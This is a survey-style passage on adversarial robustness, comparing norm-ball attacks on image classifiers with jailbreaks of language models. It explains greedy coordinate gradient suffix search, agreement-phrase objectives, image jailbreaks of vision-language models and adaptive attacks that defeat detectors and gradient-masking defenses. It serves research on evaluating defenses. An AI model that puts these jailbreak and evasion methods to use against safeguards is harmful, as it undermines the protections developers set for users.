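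Defenders cannot train against attacks that do not exist yet. To simulate this, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, designed four new attacks: worst-case versions of fog, snow, JPEG compression and a wavy texture called Gabor noise. They added a warping attack and one that limits the sum of all pixel changes, for a total of six held-out attacks. They adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet categories.

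Some attacks are much stronger than others, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore divided a network's accuracy under an attack, summed over six sizes of change, by the best accuracy that networks trained on that same attack could reach. A score of 100 means "as good as training on this attack directly". For networks trained with a limit on each pixel, the scores were:

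| Limit per pixel in training | Clean accuracy | Score against the per-pixel attack | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate norm-ball training tripled the held-out score, so it teaches a network something general. When the per-pixel limit was raised past about 8/255, the score on the attack used in training kept rising for a while, but the held-out score fell. Limiting the overall size of the change during training, instead of the change to each pixel, did somewhat better, with a best held-out score of 50.7, half of what direct training achieves.

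Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran the largest comparison of this kind, *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including recolouring and warping, each at 20 strengths, for 2,880 tests in all. Average robustness across the attacks had improved, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. The worst case is a harsh measure because one very strong setting is enough to give a model a low score, but it is the relevant measure if the attacker can try all 180 combinations of attack type and strength and keep the one that works.

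Dai and colleagues also sort threat models by whether the defender knows all, some or none of the attacks to come. They consider knowing some of them the realistic case for images. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, measured a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness across types of image change on leading CIFAR-10 models.

Scale may help more against loosely defined changes than narrow training does. Zimmerli and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change and tested 36 recent vision models on masks, pasted-in objects, artistic renderings and other alterations. The best one, a large model trained without labels, misclassified 10.3% of the pictures it had got right before they were altered. On average, a model with ten times as many weights had an attack success rate about 13 percentage points lower. But the researchers didn't search for the worst alteration of each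 picture, so these figures probably understate how often the models can be fooled. Six people who sorted masked pictures into ten categories got more than 93% right even at the hardest level.

### Real attackers and the ball

The experiments above assume restrictions on the attacker and vary them. Gilmer and colleagues asked which restrictions real attackers face. They sorted the restrictions into five kinds and looked for a real system that would fit each.

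| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered input from a given original | None found |
| The content of a given original must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and human guards |
| The input must carry some payload | Spam, malware |
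| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The norm ball is closest to the first row, for which Gilmer and colleagues found no example. People who watch a pirated boxing match do not mind if the picture is cropped or has a strange border. A spammer composes the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misses it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a vandal could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

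They also tried two crude attacks on Mądry's team's 2017 MNIST model, which nobody had broken within the perturbation limit used in its training. One attack changed only the background around the digit, by any amount, and cut the model's accuracy to 0%. The other drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed six tries to find an error.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defense with higher error on unaltered pictures, as robust models have, should count as less secure, because an attacker can simply submit ordinary pictures until one is misclassified. Goodfellow objected, in a passage under his own name, that errors differ in how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. For example, the one-step attack finds an error almost every time on an undefended model, however rare such errors are among all possible pictures. Goodfellow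 seems right, at least for attackers who can compute gradients or get them from a similar model.

Defenders of the ball, including Goodfellow and Mądry, responded in the paper by Carlini and colleagues. They conceded that the ball is "highly limited" and does not match real threats, but argued that it is a useful first test because a model that cannot withstand small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against attackers who can do more.

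This is a good argument for testing inside the ball, if the real attacker can find the small changes, but a weaker one for a decade of training inside it. Engstrom's MNIST model and Kang's networks at 32/255 did better inside the ball than the models they were compared with, but worse on later tests.

### Why text has no natural ball

The image problem and the language problem also differ in the rule that the model has to keep. For an image classifier, with f for the model, the rule is:

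f(x′) = the correct label of x, for every x′ close to x

For a language model trained to refuse, with H for the set of answers that give forbidden help, it is:

f(x) is not in H, for every x

Unlike the image rule, the language rule is not defined relative to an original input, x, so Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks have no meaningful bound comparable to the norm ball.

Researchers who test language models have no agreed measure of attack size that they can increase in steps, so they have no standard easier version of the problem to start with. Image researchers can report a classifier's accuracy at perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and watch it fall gradually.

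Attackers can also tamper with the model itself. Researchers generally don't study image attackers who retrain the classifier, since such attackers could just make it inaccurate. But further training is a serious attack on a downloadable language model, because the attacker succeeds if the model gives the forbidden answer, even if it loses many of its other abilities.

The contrast with images is weaker than it looks, though, because most of the real image attackers in Gilmer's table were not confined to a norm ball either. Researchers added that limit because they wanted a problem they could measure. Rando and colleagues mention the view that language researchers could have done the same, for instance by considering only jailbreaks made of a fixed-length prefix, but mostly chose to study unrestricted attackers from the start. On this view, the image problem was easier partly because researchers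 had restricted it, and the image results most relevant to jailbreaks are those on attacks outside the ball.

### Hard cases for a rule about outputs

Three kinds of request show that "never give this help" is not as simple a rule as it sounds next to "label every picture correctly". The example used here is the publisher's chatbot that must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel.

A reader asks the chatbot to repeat the sentence "The gardener did it." If the chatbot complies and the gardener is guilty, its output names the murderer, but the reader has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues make the same point about asking a model to repeat harmful text, which reveals no meaningful weakness but counts as a failure under a literal rule about outputs. The obvious fix is to count only help that the user did not already have, but then the rule depends on the input too. The fix also needs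 care, because a reader who asks the chatbot to repeat the sentence only if it is true gets the same words back and learns the answer.

Suppose a chatbot must not reveal the culprit in a mystery novel. A reader asks where each character was on the night of the crime. Each answer is an ordinary fact about the plot, but together they leave one suspect. To forbid this, the rule has to cover the whole series of answers, which may be spread over several accounts or several companies' models. A threat model for a chatbot therefore has to state how many questions the attacker may ask and what else they can consult.

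An editor at the publishing house asks who the murderer is because she is checking the back-cover text. She uses the same words as a reader who wants the ending spoiled. A defense that uses only the text of the question cannot answer her and refuse the reader. The publisher can refuse both, answer both, or find out some other way who is asking.

Disagreement over what counts as harm is a large problem for real systems. Schwinn and colleagues note that judgements of harm vary with context, culture and personal values, and that developers train their models to different standards. Some jailbreak benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, though some developers never tried to prevent it. The resulting scores reflect differences in policy as well as weakness under attack.

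These cases weigh against the view that jailbreaks are easier because the forbidden output is fixed. They are not a reason to return to the perturbation ball used for images, because limiting how far the input may stray from some original would not settle any of them.

### Substitute bounds

Researchers have proposed several limits on text attacks that could serve the same purpose as the perturbation ball used for images. Each makes robustness to some attacks measurable but excludes others that people use in practice.

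The simplest threat model limits length. The attacker may add, say, 20 tokens after a harmful request and change nothing else. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 10^100 possible additions form a finite, well-defined set, and in some cases defenders can prove things about such attacks (see the section on proof). But this threat model excludes every attack that rewords the request, wraps it in a story or spreads it over a conversation. Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which putting a harmful request in the past tense, or phrasing it politely, was enough to get past most leading models of the time.

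Edit distance, the number of words or characters changed, would cover some rewording, but it measures similarity in meaning less well than the norm ball measures similarity in appearance. A request about shooting a photo and one about shooting a person differ by a word, while two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. So even the assumption that nearby inputs deserve the same answer, which worked for images, fails for text.

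A set of paraphrases gets closer to what people mean by "the same request". In practice, though, another language model will decide what counts as a paraphrase, and attackers may be able to fool that model too. Gilmer and colleagues had the same worry about images, where the best measures of similarity were neural networks. Paraphrases also leave out different requests that yield the same secret, such as the one for the murderer's diary entry.

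A limit on distance in embedding space is the threat model most like the original ball. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attacker with the weights can shift these numbers slightly in the direction of the gradient, as PGD does with pixels. Most shifted embeddings correspond to no text, so an attacker who can only type could not send them. A typed jailbreak may also lie far outside any small ball. Schwinn and colleagues say that critics consider this threat model unrealistic and that it is mainly relevant as a tool for development. Some developers train against such attacks (see the section on new jailbreaks).

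A threat model can also require attacks to read like normal text, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. This rules out the gibberish strings that automated searches often produce but still allows role-play and persuasion.

Another approach limits the attacker's money or time instead of the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential critique of image defenses, warns against this. If two defenses are otherwise equally robust, one that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Schwinn and colleagues, however, include the attacker's effort in their threat models because it makes them more realistic.

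Both positions make sense for their own purposes. Ten seconds of computing deters nobody, but raising the cost of an attack to a hundred thousand dollars keeps out most of the people who might try it. However, testers can only measure the cost of the attacks they know, and the next attacker may find a cheaper one. A universal jailbreak also needs to be found only once, after which everyone else can use it for free, and a cost high enough to stop a teenager would not stop a government.

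### The case for simpler goals

If no bound on the input is satisfactory, researchers can simplify the forbidden output instead, as Schwinn and colleagues propose. A typical jailbreak study has three parts: a collection of harmful requests, a search for inputs that make the model begin its answer by agreeing, and a second language model that judges whether the answer was harmful. Choices in each part affect the result. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly better than random guessing, and they add that a company may change its judge without notice.

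They suggest two kinds of replacement. One is a narrow rule that is easy to check, such as "do not use slurs", which researchers can test without a judge model or a collection of dangerous material. The other is a model fine-tuned to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a particular hidden phrase. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key.

An image attack with no limit on the changes it can make must always succeed, because the attacker can swap in a different picture. If it fails, the attack is faulty, and researchers used this as a standard check on whether a defense had been tested properly. When Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025, automated attacks often failed even against undefended language models, so a failed attack was weak evidence that a defense worked. The hidden phrase solves this problem because researchers know that a successful input exists.

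Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to simplified problems, which is that they can give a false sense of security. Image models that withstood norm-ball attacks, for example, failed when colours or weather changed. People found the past-tense trick by working on real chatbots, and no automated search had found it. Testing one model with a hidden key also leaves out the filters and account monitoring that deployed systems have. Schwinn and colleagues therefore offer their simple goals as a complement to work on real systems.

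Results from image classifiers suggest that these goals are useful for comparing attack methods but much riskier as targets for defenses. They suit comparisons because a search that cannot find a phrase known to exist is a bad search. As a defense target, though, a list of slurs can teach a model to avoid those words without teaching it to withhold dangerous help. Kang's networks similarly learned to withstand larger pixel changes but got worse at handling fog and snow. Rando and colleagues, who also want formal problems for scientific work, add that researchers who cannot make progress on these have little hope of making progress on the vaguer ones.

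## Finding the worst input: images compared with text

Adversarial training and robustness testing both depend on a search for the worst input. If the search misses bad inputs, the model never trains on them, and testing makes it look safer than it is. Image researchers have a search that needs little compute and usually gets close to the worst case. Nobody has an equally good one for text, which causes much of the disagreement about whether language models are easier to defend than image classifiers.

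### Why the search is cheap on images

An image classifier's loss depends only on the probability it gives the correct label, so raising the loss directly serves the attacker's goal of causing a wrong classification. Pixels also vary almost continuously. The attacker can brighten one by 2/255, and the gradient predicts fairly well how such a small change affects the loss. PGD repeatedly computes the gradient and makes small changes that raise the loss. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that one to five gradient computations are enough to attack an image model.

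An image classifier is unusual in computer security because attackers can follow a gradient to inputs that fool it. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini contrasts this with ordinary compiled software, which has no gradient that leads to its bugs, so people have to find them one by one.

### Text has no small steps

An attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for a token's embedding too, but acting on it is difficult. Suppose an embedding is a single number z, and the attacker wants to lower the loss (z − 1)². The current token has z = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2, so raising z a little lowers the loss. If z were a pixel, the attacker would move it to 0.1, then 0.2, and so on until the loss reached zero at z = 1.

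But suppose the only other tokens in the vocabulary are at 1.5 and 3. The gradient predicts a drop of 2 for each unit of z, so the token at 3 looks best, with a predicted drop of 6. Its real loss is 4, which is higher than the starting loss. The token at 1.5 has a predicted drop of only 3, but its real loss is 0.25. The attacker learns this only by running the model on both tokens.

Real embeddings are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and replacing one token changes how the model processes all the others. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising tokens but still has to try them.

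### A stand-in for harm

The attacker also needs a loss to minimize. Carlini told an audience that he did not know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even a perfect function of this kind would not help much, because almost every small change to a refused request leads to another refusal, and the attacker could not tell which changes brought the request closer to succeeding.

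Attackers therefore optimize a stand-in, usually the chance that the model begins its answer by agreeing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the loss

L(x) = −log p(agreeing phrase | x)

where x is the whole input. For the chatbot that must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel, the phrase might be "Sure, the murderer is". Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Take a phrase of three tokens. If the chatbot gives the first one 0.1% and each of the other two 90%, the phrase has a probability of 0.081% and the loss is 7.1. Raising the first token's probability to 50% brings the loss down to 0.9. This number moves a little with almost every change to the input, so the search can tell a better input from a worse one while the chatbot is still refusing.

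The stand-in is useful because a model that has started to comply usually continues. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found the same with harmful openings. They also gave a practical reason for scoring only a fixed opening, which is that it takes one pass through the model. To score the full answer, the attacker would have to generate it token by token and compute gradients through all of those passes.

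Getting the model to output "Sure" is still only a stand-in for getting it to reveal the secret, and it can mislead in both directions. An input can make the model output "Sure" and then write a joke, which is why Zou and colleagues chose a phrase that also repeats the request. A model can also reveal the secret without agreeing, like the chatbot that refuses to name the murderer but prints the murderer's diary. So a search that never gets the model to output "Sure" is weak evidence that the secret is safe.

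### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The method that Zou and colleagues introduced, greedy coordinate gradient search, adds 20 tokens after a harmful request and improves them one swap at a time:

1. Start with 20 arbitrary tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the stand-in loss at each of the 20 positions. For each position, list the 256 tokens that the gradient predicts would lower the loss the most.
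3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each to get its real loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and go back to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

Step 2 makes the unreliable prediction from the small example above, and step 3 checks it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible swaps in each round. The gradient narrows them to 5,120, and the method tests 512 of those. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as "close to random search", which is accurate for step 3 but slightly understates the gradient's role in step 2.

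Zou and colleagues compared it with three earlier methods. The attacker had to make a model output an exact harmful sentence, using 20 tokens and 500 rounds. The targets were two openly available chat models:

| Search method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 88% | 57% |

GBDA treats the choice of token as if it were continuous, which makes it the closest of these methods to the image recipe, and it never succeeded. AutoPrompt is almost the same as the new method and tests the same number of candidates, but in each round it chooses one position in advance and tries swaps only there. It failed in 97% of its attacks on Llama 2. A tester who had only AutoPrompt would have attributed those failures to the model's robustness rather than to AutoPrompt's search method.

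The team also optimized a single suffix on many requests and several open models at once, then tried it on commercial models whose weights they did not have. When they counted a request as answered if any of a handful of suffixes worked, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the open models kept improving.

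### What the search costs

Searching for one 20-token suffix takes 256,000 model evaluations (500 rounds of 512 candidates), while adversarial training uses about ten gradient steps per image. Jain and colleagues put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude. They compare 513,000 evaluations, because the search ran on two models, with as little as one gradient computation for an image. Finding a single suffix could take hours, even on several graphics processors. The search tries 256,000 of about 10⁹⁰ possible strings (32,000 to the power 20).

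The search takes too much compute to run afresh on every example at every training update. The section on new jailbreaks covers what developers do instead.

Unlike image search, text search can also become less successful when the attacker has more inputs to choose from. A larger norm ball contains the smaller one, so its worst image is at least as bad, and PGD takes no more computation to run. A longer suffix gives the attacker more possible strings to search with the same number of evaluations. When Jain and colleagues searched for suffixes that also read somewhat like normal text, suffixes of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 34% for 5 tokens and 32% for 20.

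The search struggled to meet that second requirement. The suffixes are usually gibberish, so a filter that blocks text with high perplexity caught practically all of them. An attacker can respond by adding perplexity to the loss. Jain and colleagues would expect an optimizer to satisfy both aims easily on images. But on text, as they gave perplexity more weight, the attack soon worked less often than the harmful request alone. They concluded that simple filters might be more useful for language than they were for images, but warned that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change in the future".

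### Attacks that miss answers known to exist

When an attack on a language model fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on problems whose answers they already knew, much like the hidden phrase described earlier.

They took snippets of text after which a language model nearly always produces the same token, such as "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". Then they put up to a million short token strings in front of each snippet and looked for rare cases where the model produced something else. With "The first name [" in front, for example, the model may produce a closing bracket. They kept outcomes that came up about once in a million strings. For each one, the test was to find a string of the same length that makes the model produce that token. At least one solution had to exist, because brute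 force had already found it.

On GPT-2, a small early model, the better of two leading attacks solved 11.1% of these tests and the other solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

The test does not involve refusals, and both attacks predate greedy coordinate gradient search, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's attacks. They do show that a text attack can fail in most cases where a solution exists. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would break models trained to refuse. Zou and colleagues published one the following month, and two people worked on both papers.

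### Language models that accept images

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. A vision component turns the picture into lists of numbers shaped like token embeddings, which the language model processes alongside the words. An attacker with the weights can then follow the gradient from the first words of the answer back to the pixels. The refusal training, harmful request and stand-in objective are the same as in a text attack, but the attacker can adjust the input in small steps.

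Carlini and colleagues attacked models through both text and images. In the text attacks, they changed up to 30 tokens in a conversation to try to make Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase, and their best attack worked 8% of the time. In the image attacks, they ran PGD for up to 500 steps on several models, including Mini GPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. These attacks worked every time, with only small changes to the starting image.

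A more closely matched comparison comes from Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. In their version of MiniGPT-4, a picture takes up the same room as 32 tokens, so they gave the text attack exactly 32 tokens. Both attacks ran for 5,000 rounds and tried to make the same 66 hateful sentences more likely. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss. The team then put 40 harmful requests to the model together with each attack, sampled ten answers to each, and read them. The table gives the share of answers that did what the request asked:

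| Input added to the request | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Attacked picture, at most 16/255 per pixel | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Attacked picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Attacked text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences contained nothing about committing crimes, yet the attacked pictures made the model much more willing to help with crimes. With the attacked text, it was less willing than with an ordinary picture. Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees images are easier to attack, and that better text search could narrow the gap. Their caution was justified, because they searched for text with AutoPrompt, which greedy coordinate gradient search soon beat.

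Images also differ from text in ways other than being continuous. Refusal training mostly uses text, so a model may not have learned to refuse harmful requests in pictures. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 encoded harmful requests. The model complied with 40.9% when the code was visual and 10.7% when an equivalent code was in text. The attack used no gradients, so some of the weakness to images is unrelated to search. Adding vision to a language model can also weaken its safety training, although MiniGPT-4 avoids this because its makers left Vicuna's weights unchanged. Image attacks are therefore good evidence that refusal training gives little protection against an attacker with an effective search method, but they do not measure exactly how much of text's resistance comes from its being discrete.

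### Image jailbreaks that stay with one model

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights needs an attack that transfers from another model, and in this setting images turned out to be less dangerous than the white-box results suggest. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept images. Its attacks broke every model they targeted in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language component had safety training. The same images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision component or a language model with the target.

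Attacking eight models at once produced a picture that broke all eight, in about as many steps as breaking one, but it broke no others. Attacks transferred only between near-copies, such as models with the same starting weights and slightly different training data. On a score for harmful and useful answers, the attacked model reached about 87.5%, while its near-copies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. An attack on eight near-copies together worked almost as well on a ninth as a direct attack would, but an outsider rarely has eight near-copies of a commercial model.

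Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom. Their pictures had about 10 to the power of two million possible versions, against roughly 10¹⁰⁰ for a 20-token suffix. The search can therefore find a picture that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, without finding a weakness that all models share. A text search has fewer options, so its successes may be more likely to exploit a shared weakness. This is a conjecture, but later work fits it. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricted which pictures the search could use and rewarded answers with the right meaning rather than exact words. The resulting pictures transferred to unfamiliar models, although the search had attacked only one.

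### Do fewer dimensions make text easier to defend?

Text has fewer dimensions than images in the sense that it has fewer possible inputs, but that doesn't make it easier to defend. Both sets of inputs are far too large to check, and in the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the attacker searched the larger set, images, faster.

A better version of the claim is that an attacker needs many dimensions to do damage with small changes. In the linear model described earlier, tiny changes to 3,072 inputs add up to a large effect. A 20-token suffix has only 20 positions to change, so the worst suffix may really be less harmful than the worst picture. Schaeffer's team easily broke eight models at once, which also suggests this. But the 20-token limit is chosen by the experimenter, and people who ignore it find jailbreaks without using gradients (see the section on testing against informed attackers).

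Carlini replied that text may be easier to defend but is harder to check. The evidence for his reply is more direct than the evidence for the claim he was answering. Whenever text attacks did worse than image attacks in an experiment, either the text model was harder to attack or the search was too weak. The tests with known answers and the jump from 3% to 57% on Llama 2 show that weak search is at least part of the reason. A company can still benefit if attackers cannot find the jailbreaks that exist, but only until somebody improves the search.

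Search in text is improving, though not mainly by copying the methods used on images. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still called gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that work on the text directly. One is reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and is rewarded for those that come closest to working. *Red-TTT* (2026) continued to train the attacking model during the attack, which raised average success from 55.9% to 72.4% with 120 attempts per request. AI agents can also design the search methods. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents with access to more than 30 published methods wrote new ones, mostly by recombining known parts, that beat all the published methods on the same computing budget. Against one openly available safeguard classifier, the best published method succeeded on 48% of test requests and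 the best new one on 80%.

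## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows how it works

Even a strong search finds nothing if the tester aims it at the wrong target. Suppose the publisher of the detective novels adds a filter that blocks every message containing the word "murderer". The publisher tests the filter on last year's successful jailbreaks, which all use that word, so the attack success rate drops to 0%. A reader who knows about the filter can still get past it by typing "killer" instead.

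A static attack is a fixed attack reused from earlier work, while an adaptive attack is designed against the particular defense being tested. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner require that the attacker goes after the defender has settled every detail and may use anything the threat model does not rule out. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker gets another turn. This applies Kerckhoffs' principle to testing. The defender is at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to show that none exists.

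Image researchers took several years to make adaptive tests routine, and even then many of their tests were too weak.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016 defensive distillation looked promising. The developer trains a network with its logits (the raw scores that it turns into probabilities) divided by a constant such as 100. A second network, with the same division, then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The developer removes the division after training. An attack that changes a few pixels of a handwritten digit succeeded about 95% of the time on ordinary networks but less than 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also stopped the one-step attack.

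*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why the earlier attacks failed. The second network makes up for the division by producing logits about 100 times larger, so it becomes extremely confident when the division is removed. With two categories and logits of 10 and 0, the losing category gets a probability of about 0.005%, and changing a pixel moves that number a little. With logits of 1,000 and 0, the probability is so small that the computer stores it as zero. The gradient is then zero too, so it can't show the attacker which pixels to change. The original attack avoided this problem by using the logits instead, but it gave equal weight to all changes in them, even those that don't affect the answer, such as raising a losing logit from −100 to −90. Distillation made these irrelevant changes much larger.

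Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack mainly by putting the division back during the search. Dividing every logit by 100 never changes which one is largest, so a picture that fools the divided network also fools the real one. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, compared with 86% on an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) succeeded every time.

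### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject attacked pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors against attackers who did not know there was a detector, attackers who knew its type but not its weights, and attackers who knew everything about it.

Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognize attacked digits. One added an eleventh category, "adversarial", to the ten digits, and the other was a separate network. They caught 98.5% and 98% of the attacks by someone who didn't know about them. An attacker who did know could treat the classifier and the detector as a single network with eleven categories and search for a picture that it classified as the wrong digit. This worked every time, and the pictures needed only about 10% more change than those made without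 knowledge of the detectors. The detectors had learned what attacks on an undefended classifier look like, and the attacker could make attacks that looked different.

On CIFAR-10 these two detectors were bad even against the unaware attacker. To catch 70% of attacks, they also had to flag 40% of ordinary pictures. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against an attacker who knew everything about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner also found that the obvious loss function for the attack often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so a tester who knows the design and tries to adapt the attack to it can still overestimate the defense.

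### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a defense hides or distorts the gradient that attackers follow without fixing the model's errors. Athalye and his co-authors examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on gradient masking.

**Shattered gradients.** Some step in the defense has no useful gradient. If a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the network with the rounding but computes the gradient as if the rounding were not there. Rounding hardly alters the picture, so this gradient is usually good enough.

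A defense has stochastic gradients when it changes the image or the network at random on each run. The gradient from one run is then correct only for that run, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defense cleans up the picture by running a network repeatedly. This is equivalent to running one very deep network, so the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can replace the cleaning with something simpler when computing the gradient, or search over other variables that avoid the problem.

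The table has one defense of each kind. The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 8/255. The second row counts only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
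| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the second defense had considered an attack that covers more of the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The attack turned out to be easy, because averaging over a sample of the choices was enough.

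The two defenses that did not mask gradients were Mądry's adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it that kept 15% against changes about half as large. The variant's designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16%.

Adding a masking defense to adversarial training could also make it less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The training images came from a weak attack, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

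Athalye and his co-authors listed signs that a defense is masking gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attacker with no limit on the change still fails sometimes.
- Random guessing inside the norm ball finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not help the attacker.

A tester can check all of these without inventing a new attack. One of them appeared in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, where attacks built on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

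### Thirteen more defenses

Almost no image defense came with an adaptive test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defenses from the main conferences. Nearly all of these had adaptive tests, but the attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

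The defense k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps its largest few values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the picture makes the loss jump to a new level, where it stays flat until the next jump. This makes the gradient at any single point useless to an attacker. Together with adversarial training, the defense had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each picture from 20,000 random points nearby and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. The designers had relied on attacks borrowed from a separately trained copy of the network, which are often weak, though the designers believed them to be the strongest black-box test.

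*The Odds are Odd* proposes another defense, which adds random noise to a picture and rejects it if the logits shift too much, and reports that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary attacks are easy to catch this way because they produce pictures that are either barely misclassified, so noise flips them back, or misclassified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an unaltered picture from another category and searched for a change that gave the attacked picture the same logits. The defense then caught at most 17% of attacks, and none after they averaged over the random noise during the search.

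Some defenses had more basic flaws. One classifier used random sampling and got the same unaltered picture wrong 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the picture until the classifier failed. Another defense ended by computing an exponential and then taking its logarithm. These operations cancel mathematically, but in computer arithmetic they ruined the gradients, and removing them broke the defense.

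Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses without new techniques, using simpler attacks than the designers had tried. A common mistake among the designers was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defense without changing it for the new one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They had chosen the defenses to cover a range of ideas, so their results do not estimate the share of all published defenses that would fail. They also did not claim that the ideas behind the defenses were worthless.

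### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Results from different papers are hard to compare if every test depends on the tester's skill and honesty. Croce and Hein (2020) addressed part of this problem with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning, which they introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A model counts as robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks.

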